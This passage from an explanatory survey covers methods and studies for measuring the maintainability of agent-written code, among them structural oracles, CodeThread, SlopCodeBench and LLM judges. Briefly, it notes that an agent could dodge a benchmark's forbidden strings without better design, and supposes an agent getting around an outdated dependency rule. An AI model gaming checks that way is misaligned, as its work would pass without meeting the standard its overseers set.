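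### Comparing the intended design with the actual one

A design can also go wrong because an expected connection is missing. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, described a way to find both kinds of departure:

1. An engineer draws the intended design as modules joined by arrows.
2. A tool extracts the actual connections from the source code, such as which function calls which.
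3. The engineer writes a map that assigns files or functions to modules.
4. A second tool uses the map to turn the actual connections into connections between modules, then compares them with the drawing.

If H is the set of connections in the drawing and S the set found in the code, the comparison has three results. Convergences are in both sets (H ∩ S), divergences are only in the code (S \ H), and absences are only in the drawing (H \ S). With invented counts, and a currency module added for rounding, the bill-sharing application might give this:

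| Connection | In the drawing? | Calls found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens to billing | Yes | 14 | Convergence |
| Billing to storage | Yes | 9 | Convergence |
| Screens to storage | No | 2 | Divergence |
| Billing to currency | Yes | 0 | Absence |

The absence may mean that someone wrote new rounding code inside billing when the currency module already handled rounding. A single screen that did its own arithmetic would be harder to spot. If the other screens called billing, the first row would still be a convergence, unless the engineer had mapped each screen separately.

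Murphy and colleagues tried the method with a developer who knew Unix virtual memory systems well but had never worked on NetBSD, a Unix system of about 250,000 lines. He drew the design he expected and mapped the relevant files to its modules in seven lines. The tool compared his drawing with more than 15,000 extracted calls in 20 seconds. Among other things, it found unexpected calls from the file system to the pager, the module that moves data between memory and disk. He had to work out for himself why they were there, and after studying them he concluded that they were optimisations that relied on information from the pager.

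A Microsoft engineer used the same method on Excel for four weeks, computing several models a day with a map of almost 1,000 entries. *Assisting an Experimental Reengineering of Excel with Reflexion Models* (Murphy and Notkin, 1996) reports that the method let him assess and plan the reengineering faster and with more confidence than expected with conventional techniques. These are case studies by the method's inventors, without a comparison group. Unlike ArchUnit, the method was meant to help engineers understand code. Murphy and colleagues explicitly did not intend to enforce a design, though they did find a few breaches of the intended layers in one program.

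### Propagation cost

Propagation cost measures how far a change could spread through a program, and it requires no drawing of the intended design. It is calculated from a dependency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever the module in the row depends directly on the module in the column.

Suppose screens depend on billing, billing depends on storage, and storage depends on currency to read saved amounts. Screens then depend on currency indirectly, through billing and storage. The table adds indirect dependencies like this one and counts each module as connected to itself.

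| | Screens | Billing | Storage | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Screens** | Self | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| **Billing** | None | Self | Direct | Indirect |
| **Storage** | None | None | Self | Direct |
| **Currency** | None | None | None | Self |

Ten of the 16 cells have a connection, so the propagation cost is 10 / 16, or 62.5%. In matrix terms, if D is the table of direct dependencies and I marks each module's connection to itself, the filled cells are those above zero in

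```
V = I + D + D² + D³
```

because Dᵏ counts the routes of exactly k steps. The propagation cost is the number of filled cells divided by n², where n is the number of modules.

Suppose an agent makes the currency module call a screen to find out the user's language. This dependency creates a cycle, so every module then depends, directly or indirectly, on every other, and the propagation cost rises from 62.5% to 100%. A maintainer could compute the propagation cost before and after each patch and look closely at any patch that raises it sharply.

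*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2005) compares Linux with Mozilla using propagation cost and related measures. Linux was more modular than Mozilla's first version, but Mozilla's developers then deliberately redesigned it, and the new version was more modular than Linux. So the measures responded to an effort to improve the structure. MacCormack and colleagues call their results exploratory, and a comparison of two products cannot show how much maintenance work a lower propagation cost saves.

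The measure also counts dependencies through which changes rarely pass. In Parnas's second index program, the other modules call the line-storage module, so the matrix counts them as exposed to it. But changing how that module packs its characters doesn't affect the others, which was the purpose of the design.

### Needle in the Repo

A general dependency rule can't check whether a particular patch reused the right function or put new code in the right module. Such a check usually takes a structural oracle, a program that checks how a solution is built rather than what it outputs. In *Needle in the Repo* (March 2026), Zhu and colleagues wrote one for each of 21 small C++ repositories.

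Each repository comes with a request that a programmer can meet in at least two ways, one that keeps to the existing design and one that takes a shortcut. The request does not hint at this choice. Ten tasks require a single change, and the other 11 require several in turn, each building on the code the model left after the previous one. A solution must pass hidden functional tests and the hidden structural oracle.

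Zhu and colleagues ran 23 configurations of models once on each task. Eleven were agents that could explore the repository, and 12 were models called directly. The configurations solved 36.2% of the tasks on average, with the agents averaging 45.0% and the direct models 28.2%. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both running as agents, did best, each solving 12 of the 21 tasks.

Each task belongs mainly to one of nine dimensions of maintainability:

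| Dimension | What a good solution does | Pass rate | Configurations passing each task, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership and lifecycle | Keeps changes to stored data in the part responsible for it | 58.7% | 23, 4 |
| Change locality | Keeps a small change in one place | 47.8% | 5, 10, 18 |
| Side-effect isolation | Keeps logging and similar effects out of the core logic | 47.8% | 21, 1 |
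| Testability and determinism | Lets tests control the clock and random numbers | 44.9% | 21, 8, 2 |
| Extension structure | Adds behaviour without piling up special cases | 41.3% | 0, 19 |
| Reuse and awareness of the repository | Uses the code that is already there | 31.9% | 0, 22, 0 |
| Interfaces and substitutability | Keeps interfaces narrow and implementations interchangeable | 26.1% | 2, 10 |
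| Responsibility decomposition | Keeps separate jobs in separate parts | 15.2% | 0, 7 |
| Dependency control | Avoids needless dependencies | 4.3% | 2, 0 |

The last column shows that results vary greatly between tasks in the same dimension, so the ranking of dimensions could easily change with different tasks. For example, almost every configuration passed one of the reuse tasks, but none passed the other two.

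The 4.3% for dependency control comes from two tasks, on which 2 of 46 attempts succeeded. Zhu and colleagues list both as examples of models starting the right redesign but not carrying it through the repository. The resulting code typically did not compile or failed both kinds of check, so the figure doesn't show that models usually produce working code with bad dependencies.

Broken behaviour accounts for most of the failures in the whole benchmark. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages.

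| Outcome | Number | Share of 483 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and the structural oracle | 175 | 36.2% |
| Passed the tests, failed the structural oracle | 64 | 13.3% |
| Failed the tests, passed the structural oracle | 152 | 31.5% |
| Failed both | 50 | 10.4% |
| Did not build | 42 | 8.7% |

The agents could read files but could not compile or run anything. An ordinary coding agent, which can do both, would have noticed and fixed many of these errors. This restriction probably also explains part of the drop from 53.5% on single-change tasks to 20.6% on multi-step tasks, where an early mistake can spoil later work.

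The second row shows the wrongly accepted patches. Of the 239 solutions that passed the tests, 64 (about 27%) failed the structural oracle. The researchers designed every task to make a shortcut tempting, so the share in everyday work could be much lower. The paper is inconsistent about where these 64 failures occurred. Its text reports 17 in the `add` task, 16 in a refactoring task and 15 in a task about passing data from one module to the next, but the counts in one of its tables are lower and add up to only 32. The figures in the text match the overall percentages, so they are probably correct.

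In the handover task, the shortcut was to validate or add to the data in the function that passes it on, although that was the receiving module's job. The program behaves correctly either way, but a developer looking for the validation code would find some of it in the wrong module.

### How one structural oracle works, and how it can go wrong

The 21 tasks include the one with the short filter form, `status=open, priority=3`, which a model could support by reusing the repository's filter code or by writing a second parser.

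The published part of its oracle looks for traces of a second parser in the program's text. Its first check amounts to this:

```python
if "std::stoi" in content or "std::isdigit" in content:
    fail("duplicate number parsing")
```

`std::stoi` turns text into a whole number, and `std::isdigit` tests whether a character is a digit. Another check rejects code that contains the name `ParseInlineFilter`, at least one field name, and at least two of the existing error messages.

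These strings are only clues. Applied to some other solutions an agent might write, the first check would give the wrong answer in both directions:

| Possible solution | Sound design? | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Hands everything to the existing code, with a comment that `std::stoi` is unnecessary here | Yes | Fails |
| Moves the existing number parsing into a new shared file that both routes use | Yes | Fails if it reads that file |
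| Repeats the number parsing with `std::from_chars`, another standard function | No | Passes |

The oracle's check for `ParseInlineFilter` would miss the third solution if the agent had given its function another name, though the other checks might catch it.

Zhu and colleagues respond that they use the strings only as signals within a repository they designed, never as general measures of quality. They also tested each oracle on intended solutions, typical shortcuts and near misses, and revised it until it reliably told them apart. This testing is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't show how often an experienced C++ programmer would agree with an oracle's verdict on a solution the researchers had not anticipated.

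No configuration passed the filter task, and an overly strict oracle could explain only some of those failures. According to the paper's text, 54 of the 64 cases where working code failed on structure were in four other tasks, so at most 10 configurations can have failed the filter task on structure alone. At least 13 produced code that didn't build or didn't work.

A more robust check would examine calls, as ArchUnit and reflexion models do. It would test whether the new entry point reaches the existing validation code, regardless of function names and comments. A solution could still pass if it called the existing code but also repeated half of that code's work.

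The `add` task has a different problem, which is that programmers may disagree with the design its oracle requires. The oracle accepts a template, C++'s way of writing one definition for many types, and rejects a solution with more than one type-specific definition. The task gives some support for this choice, since it asks for further types in three successive steps, which suggests that more may follow. But the four separate functions are easy to read and also safer in one way. The template in the paper accepts any type with a `+` operator, including text, so `add` would join two words. With the separate functions, the same call would not compile. A maintainer could reasonably prefer either design, but the structural oracle fails a solution that uses the separate functions.

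The tasks and evaluators are now on the project's website, so other researchers can inspect every check, but developers can also train models on them. An agent that knew the forbidden strings could avoid them without improving its design.

### A codebase written by agents under enforced layers

Benchmarks like this one test small repositories for a few steps at most. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) of OpenAI describes the use of structural rules on a real product. A team at the company set out in August 2025 to build an internal application without writing any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote the program, tests, documentation and linters. After five months, the repository held about a million lines from roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review these pull requests but didn't have to, and agents did most of the reviewing.

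The team divided each area of the business into six layers, from data types to the user interface, and allowed dependencies in only one direction. Services that every area needs, such as login and usage monitoring, had to enter through a single interface. Custom linters and structural tests enforced these rules, along with what Lopopolo calls "taste invariants", including naming conventions, a standard form for log messages and limits on file size. The team wrote the linters' error messages as instructions to the agent for fixing the violation.

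Lopopolo says that teams usually postpone an architecture this strict until they have hundreds of engineers, but that teams using agents need it early. His reason is that Codex copied whatever patterns the repository already contained, including poor ones, and the code gradually drifted. This fits the experiments on how agents imitate nearby code.

The rules did not stop this drift. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". When that became too much, they wrote another set of principles. One is to prefer shared utilities to new helper functions, and another is not to guess at the format of incoming data. Background agents now scan the repository for departures from these principles and open pull requests to correct them. Lopopolo reports that engineers can review most of these in under a minute before the system merges them automatically. It makes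 sense to use agents as well as linters for this work, because a helper function that duplicates another can sit in the correct layer and pass every dependency test.

This is the developer's own account, from a company that sells the agent. It doesn't report defect rates or how long later changes took, and it doesn't compare the project with a similar one built without the rules. Lopopolo estimates that the team built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand, but he doesn't explain the estimate. Throughput increased as the team grew from three engineers to seven, which surprised him and would be hard to achieve in a codebase that was becoming unworkable. He cautions that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment, and that his team doesn't know how the design will hold up over years.

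### Rules can preserve a bad design

A dependency rule enforces an existing design decision, whether or not the decision was a good one. A team could write clear rules for Parnas's first index program, and the program would pass them all. The rules would then keep later patches consistent with a design in which one change to the shared tables affects every module.

Good design decisions can also become outdated. ArchUnit's *Why test your architecture?* warns that unless a program's components change with the project, developers will start forcing new features into a structure that doesn't suit them. If the bill-sharing application had to work without a connection, for example, its screens might need to read saved data directly. A coding agent held to the old rule would probably get around it, perhaps by adding a billing function that only passes the data along. The check would pass, but the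 code would be slightly worse than if the agent had broken the rule.

Engineers at OpenAI turn review comments, refactoring work and user-reported bugs into new rules, so each of those rules began with someone noticing a problem that the existing checks had allowed. Nobody will know whether the layers themselves were well chosen until someone attempts a change that they were supposed to make easy.

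## Measuring maintainability by making later changes

The most direct test of maintainability is to have someone change the code and see how well it goes. In the bill-sharing application, some programmers could get the version with one shared `split_bill` function and others the version with six pasted copies. All of them would then change the code so that whoever booked the table pays the odd cents. The researcher would compare how long each group took and how many screens they missed. Unlike writing a structural rule, this test doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand which design is better.

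Comparing how easily two versions of a program can be changed is fair only if both behave the same at the start and programmers of similar skill attempt the same change. Having people make the changes is expensive, so most recent experiments use coding agents.

### CodeThread: one later change, on human code and on agent code

In June 2026, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, presented CodeThread, a method that turns an ordinary benchmark task into two dependent ones:

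1. The researchers take a task from a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified and delete the bodies of the relevant functions, leaving their names and parameters.
2. An agent reads a description of the missing functions and writes them again. This produces an agent-written starting version. The project's original code is the human-written one.
3. An agent running the same model tries to resolve the benchmark's original issue from each starting version, and the benchmark's hidden tests grade both attempts.

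The agent-written version must pass all the pass-to-pass tests, as the original code does. Otherwise a failure in the last step might only mean that the agent had broken a function earlier, which is a correctness problem, not a maintainability problem. The agent-written version must also fail all the fail-to-pass tests, because agents sometimes fixed the original issue by accident while rewriting a function, leaving nothing to do in the last step. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that dropping these cases may make the remaining tasks less representative.

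They ran four models once on each task. The table covers the 406 tasks that all four could attempt, and its counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Resolved from human code | Resolved from agent code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 (53.2%) | 191 (47.0%) | −6.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46.1%) | 187 (46.1%) | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52.2%) | 173 (42.6%) | −9.6 points |
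| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53.4%) | 192 (47.3%) | −6.2 points |

The tasks came from four benchmarks, which gives 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Success fell in 12 of them, stayed the same in one and rose in three. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5 gained 3.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 0.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and Claude gained 6.2 points on FeatBench, a set of feature requests. Only 16 FeatBench tasks were common to all the models, so Claude's gain there is a single task and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop is two.

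Agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next, so some of these differences are due to chance. Across the full data, the two starting versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases, and the attempt that started from human code succeeded in 64.3% of them. Chance alone would give about 50%. Starting from agent code therefore seems to put these models as a group at a disadvantage, though there is no sign of this in GPT-5's overall results.

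### Why the later change failed

Patel and colleagues then ran a regression on the 405 differing cases with complete data to look for features that predicted which attempt would succeed. They included four static metrics: cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and lines of code. They compared each metric between the human-start and agent-start versions, both before and after the later change.

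None of the four metrics predicted anything when measured on the starting code. When measured after the later change, only the line count was predictive. If the agent added more lines when building on agent code than on human code, its attempt on the agent code was more likely to be the one that failed. The number of added lines describes the later change more than the code it started from.

The two versions of the starting code differed most clearly in how they handled bad input and errors. When the agent's rewritten function handled these differently from the original, the odds that only the attempt starting from human-written code succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92).

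In the bill splitter, for example, the original function raises an error when called with zero people. Suppose an agent rewrites it to return an empty list instead. No test covers this case, so both versions pass. Later, someone opens an issue requesting a message that tells users to add at least one person. The obvious fix is to catch the error and show the message, but the agent's version never raises the error, so the message never appears.

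The code in this example behaves differently in a case that the tests missed, but it isn't harder to read or badly divided. CodeThread therefore partly measures ordinary bugs that are discovered later. The original code also has an advantage, because the project's developers wrote the later tests to go with it and the models may have seen it during training.

The finding about error handling is also tentative. Patel and colleagues tested 12 features, and this one would not stay significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The regression explains little of the variation, with a pseudo-R² of 0.069. An LLM judge decided which functions handled errors differently, though its labels matched a human check in 48 of 50 cases and a second model gave a similar result. The judge also examined 262 failures on agent code and traced only 20.6% of them to a difference in behaviour left over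 from the rewriting step. The causes of most of the others are unknown.

CodeThread also leaves agents few design decisions. It fixes the functions' names and parameters, and the description lists steps for implementing them. People have already decided how to divide the program, so an agent with poor judgement about structure has little chance to show it.

### SlopCodeBench: many changes to an agent's own program

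*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) gives agents much more freedom. The benchmark, first published in March 2026 and later revised, has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. An agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint, then extends its own code at each later one. The instructions describe only the program's external behavior. The agent can't see the tests or its earlier conversations, so it has to work from its existing code.

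In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool handles only Python files and simple text patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns based on the structure of the code, then automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout its first version will have a lot to rewrite.

None of the 15 models in the main comparison completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This is a strict standard, because tests from earlier checkpoints still count, so one old mistake can fail every later checkpoint. When only the tests of core features are counted, the share of checkpoints passed fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the problems progressed, while the average cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold.

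Those trends don't prove that bad code caused the later failures. The later requests may be harder, and a larger program takes more work to extend even when it is well designed. CodeThread deals with this by also having the agent start from a human-written version, but SlopCodeBench has no such comparison.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself in two ways. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. Each function has a "mass" that combines its cyclomatic complexity with its number of lines:

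```
mass      = complexity × √lines
erosion   = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
verbosity = lines that are duplicated or flagged as wasteful / all lines
```

Suppose the bill-sharing application has three functions. One of them, `handle_command`, reads what the user typed and decides what to do. An agent added another branch to it every time someone asked for a new command.

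| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `handle_command` | 12 | 49 | 12 × √49 = 84.0 |
| `amount_owed` | 4 | 7 | 4 × √7 = 10.6 |
| `split_bill` | 1 | 3 | 1 × √3 = 1.7 |

Only `handle_command` is above the threshold, so erosion is 84.0 / 96.3, or 0.87. Before the latest commands were added, the function had a complexity of 9 and 36 lines, and erosion was zero. One modest patch caused the jump by pushing the function over the threshold.

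The score also depends on the rest of the program. If the application had another 100 units of mass in simple functions, the same `handle_command` would give an erosion of 84.0 / 196.3, or 0.43.

The agents' real programs followed the same pattern as the toy one. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function with a complexity of 13, which grew to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 by the eighth checkpoint. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and no shared helper function. Erosion rose in 77% of all runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%.

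To compare this with human work, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

These differences are large, but the comparison favours the human repositories. The agents' programs are small tools, so one long function has a large effect on the score, while some of the repositories have millions of lines. The researchers also based the 137 rules for wasteful code partly on habits they had seen in agents' code. The steps aren't equivalent either, since an agent's step is a new feature in a small program and a repository's step is the interval between two sampled commits. A high score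 can also have a reasonable explanation. The transformers library scores 0.45 for verbosity, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

### Prompts against "slop"

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether better instructions would help by giving agents an "anti-slop" prompt, which told them to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and similar habits. The table compares results from this prompt and a plain one, averaged over all checkpoints.

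| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 to 0.42 (−34%) | 0.46 to 0.31 (−33%) | 11.2% to 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 to 0.28 (−45%) | 0.33 to 0.24 (−27%) | 10.7% to 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 to 0.21 (−57%) | 0.32 to 0.21 (−34%) | 14.8% to 9.2% |

The paper is inconsistent about the size of this improvement. Its abstract gives reductions of "up to a third" in the initial code, while a later summary gives 62.3% for erosion and 34.8% for verbosity. The averages in the table are closer to the later summary, so the abstract's figure is much too low for erosion.

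The prompts reduced quality problems at the start but generally did not slow the decline. Quality worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, although GPT 5.4's code improved over time with the anti-slop prompt. A second prompt, which told agents to plan before writing, had smaller effects on quality. The two prompts raised costs by 12.1% on average, and both slightly reduced the average share of checkpoints passed in full.

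SlopCodeBench's data suggest that lower erosion hardly makes the next change easier. The correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018, compared with −0.212 for the number of lines of code. Line count also predicted the cost of the next checkpoint much better than erosion did, with a correlation of 0.502 against 0.167. Studies of human programmers had already found that many metrics add little to a line count, and the same seems to hold here. SlopCodeBench documents that agents write increasingly lopsided and repetitive code, but it doesn't establish that this is why they fail.

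### Echoes of AI: people make the later change

The best experiment in which people make the later changes is *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). The researchers preregistered it, publishing their design and planned analysis before collecting the data. In the first phase, participants submitted 76 solutions that added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, about half of them written with an AI assistant. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. Most participants in both phases were professional developers.

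| Result of the second phase | Starting from AI-assisted code | Starting from unassisted code | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −90 to +38 minutes |
| Average Code Health, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | −0.03 to +0.12 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | −1 to +1 point |
| Average self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.40 to +0.10 |

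None of the differences was statistically significant. In a second analysis, Code Health was only 0.10 points higher on the ten-point scale when the first developer had been a habitual AI user.

The trial rules out large effects better than moderate ones. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase, and with 75 they had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The interval for the effect on time runs from an hour and a half faster to more than half an hour slower. About half of all participants took breaks, which means many of the times are their own estimates.

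Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. The dropouts might matter more here than in most studies, because someone who gave up on confusing code would be evidence that it was hard to maintain, yet would not appear in the results.

It is tempting to read *Echoes of AI* as contradicting CodeThread, but the experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | CodeThread | SlopCodeBench | *Echoes of AI* |
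|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the starting code | Agents or people | Agents | People, with or without an assistant |
| Who made the later changes | Agents | The same agents | Other people, without AI |
| Number of later changes | One | Two to seven | One |
| Same task starting from human code? | Yes | No | Yes |

The participants in *Echoes of AI* worked in late 2024, mostly with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. A developer who accepts, edits or rejects an assistant's suggestions can remove bad code before anyone else sees it, while nobody does this between the two steps of CodeThread. Human successors may also cope better with an unexpected way of handling errors, or the trial may have been too small to detect a disadvantage of the size that CodeThread found. No experiment so far has changed these conditions one at a time.

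### What happened after projects adopted Cursor

Real projects go through far more changes than any of these experiments, but nobody randomly assigns them to use AI. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, therefore compared how two groups of projects changed over time. They searched for configuration files to identify 806 GitHub repositories that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and matched these with 1,380 similar repositories that had not.

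The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the change in the adopters with the change in the matched projects. Suppose the adopters go from 100 static analysis warnings to 150, while the matched projects go from 100 to 115. Adopters would presumably have gained about 15 warnings anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is the other 35.

In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain disappeared after two months. SonarQube warnings rose by 30% and total cognitive complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted. The rise in duplicated code was not statistically significant. Much of the extra complexity went along with the extra code. When the researchers accounted for how fast the projects were growing, complexity rose by about 9%.

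The estimate depends on the assumption that, without Cursor, adopters would have developed like the matched projects. He and colleagues matched projects on language and recent activity, and the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. But some teams may still have adopted Cursor because they were about to build something large, in which case part of the surge of new code would have happened without it.

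They also found that projects with more warnings and complexity added fewer lines in the following month, which they interpret as accumulated problems slowing developers down. That is plausible, but a project may also add less code because its developers have finished a feature. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025, so the results provide little evidence about current agents.

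### What merged agent code has needed since

Two 2026 studies followed agent-written code after projects merged it, and neither found the heavy maintenance burden one might expect from the Cursor results.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and looked for commits that reversed earlier work within 90 days of a merge. The table gives the share of merged pull requests followed by such a commit.

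| Author | Followed by a revert |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

None of the five agents' pull requests led to clearly more follow-up commits per changed line than human pull requests did. Only those from Codex and Devin differed significantly from human ones.

Kraishan warns that people choose which agent gets which task, so an agent that mostly receives easy jobs will look good. All the human pull requests came from 810 repositories that agents also contributed to, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests did. The Codex result covers 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from repositories with no human sample for comparison. The method also counts any commit whose message indicates a revert, if it touches the file that the pull request changed most. In a busy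 file, that commit may have undone someone else's work.

In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Shirai and colleagues (2026) followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories. The agents' files received about half as many changes as the human files in the first month, and the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of the changes to agents' files and 16.8% of the changes to human files. Feature additions were more common in the agents' files.

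A file may change rarely because it works well, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may also avoid code they find hard to understand, or that nobody may be using it. Agents may also tend to create files that need little attention in any case. The results seem to conflict with those of Xia and Miller, who found that agent-written code needed corrective changes more often than human code. The studies cover different projects and use different measures, so they don't settle which pattern is typical.

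### Does ease for agents mean ease for people?

If agents are going to make most later changes, their success at making them is the right thing to measure. But people still do much of this work. In the repositories that Sawada and colleagues studied, human accounts made 83% of the changes to files that agents had created. Some of those people were probably using AI under their own names, so the true share of human work is probably lower.

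An experiment by SonarSource, the company that makes SonarQube, gives some idea of how sensitive agents are to messy code. The experiment, reported in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026), used six pairs of repositories. The repositories in each pair behaved the same, but one had far more SonarQube warnings than the other (1,262 versus 152 in one pair). Agents had created one from the other by either degrading clean code or cleaning up messy code, and tests checked that the behaviour stayed the same.

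Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed nearly the same share of hidden tests on the cleaner code (91.3%) as on the messier code (92.1%). On the cleaner code, it read 7.1% fewer tokens (the units in which models process text) and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

Even the reduction in tokens is uncertain. In six control tasks, which involved code that was the same in both versions, the agent read 3.8% more tokens in the cleaner repositories. In the other 27 tasks, it used fewer tokens on the cleaner code in 16 and more in 11. The clearest benefit came where the cleaning had replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short, well-named ones. The agent could search for the right name instead of reading everything, and it used 35% fewer tokens.

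One explanation is that SonarQube's warnings have little to do with how hard code is to change, which would fit the warnings' poor agreement with expert opinion. Another is that agents aren't slowed down by messy code that would slow a person down. An agent can read a 2,000-line function in moments and find all six copies of the bill-splitting code with one search, while a person might take an hour to read the function and miss a copy. Trivedi and Schmitt didn't have people attempt the tasks, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

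If agents tolerate tangled code better than people do, a test in which agents make the later changes will underestimate the difficulty such code causes people. It could also overestimate other difficulties. A developer who has worked on a project for years may know that one function returns an empty list where others raise an error, whereas an agent usually has to rediscover this each time.

A project could still run such a test on its own code. Before choosing between two patches, its maintainers could have agents attempt the next few planned features on top of each. They would need many runs, because in Trivedi and Schmitt's data the highest token count among ten attempts at the same task was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. The results would also cover only the changes the maintainers had thought of.

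The most useful missing experiment would have people extend both code written by agents working alone and code written by humans, then compare the results. Patel and colleagues considered adding this experiment to CodeThread but judged that it would take too many developers.

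## Language models as judges of code quality

An LLM judge only has to read a patch, whereas testing the patch by making later changes to it takes many runs and some guesswork about what those changes will be. Unlike a static metric or a structural rule, an LLM judge can also assess whether a name suits the project or whether an existing function already does the same thing. Its verdicts are useful only if they resemble those of people who know the code well, so most studies compare the two.

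### How a judge works

A judge's prompt sets out the criteria, the code and the form of the answer. For the bill-sharing application, it might read:

```text
Judge how easy this patch will be to understand and change.
Ignore whether it works, because the tests cover that.

[the patch]
[the project's conventions]

Give a score from 1 to 5 and quote the lines that led to it.
```

A judge that scores one patch at a time suits a project that has to accept or reject each one. But scores from different models aren't comparable, since one model may give a 4 where another gives a 3. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two patches and picks the better one. This avoids the problem of differing scales, but the winner may still be too poor to merge.

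The verdict also depends on what the judge can read. If an agent pastes corrected lines into one screen of the application, a judge that reads only the patch can't detect that five other screens contain the same lines. Some judges are therefore agents that can search the repository but not edit it. In *MATHLIBPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) told one such judge to look for existing results that duplicated a new one and for the names of similar things nearby.

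Another program usually reads the judge's answer, so the answer must follow a fixed format. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found that one small general-purpose Qwen model gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs, often writing until it reached the length limit. A small Qwen model specialised in code did so on about 99%.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose a judge and a maintainer each accept or reject ten patches and agree on eight. If nearly all the patches are good, that is unimpressive, because two reviewers who accepted almost everything without reading it would agree about as often. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

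```
alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)
```

The expected disagreement is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from all 20 differ. If 18 are acceptances and 2 are rejections, it is 2 × 18 × 2 / (20 × 19), or 0.19. The table compares this case with one in which the patches are more mixed.

| | Nearly all accepted | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 8 | 5 |
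| Both reject | 0 | 3 |
| They disagree | 2 | 2 |
| Observed disagreement | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Alpha | −0.06 | 0.60 |

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The reviewers agree on 80% of patches in both columns, but only in the second is there some evidence that they are responding to the same thing.

For scores from 1 to 5, a version of alpha treats a 2 and a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 2 and a 3. With more than two raters, alpha compares every pair of raters. Some studies instead use Cohen's kappa or Scott's pi, which apply the same correction for chance agreement to two raters but estimate that agreement slightly differently.

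### Judges against individual human raters

People often disagree about how readable code is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three published collections of human ratings. In one, nine computer science students scored 124 Java methods for readability, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.23.

Mistral Large, which He and colleagues took as the best judge from the original study, had an alpha of 0.28 with the median of the nine students' scores. Its apparent slight lead over the students is based on a comparison that favours the model. The model is compared with a median, which removes much of the noise from individual opinions, whereas each student is compared with other students' individual scores.

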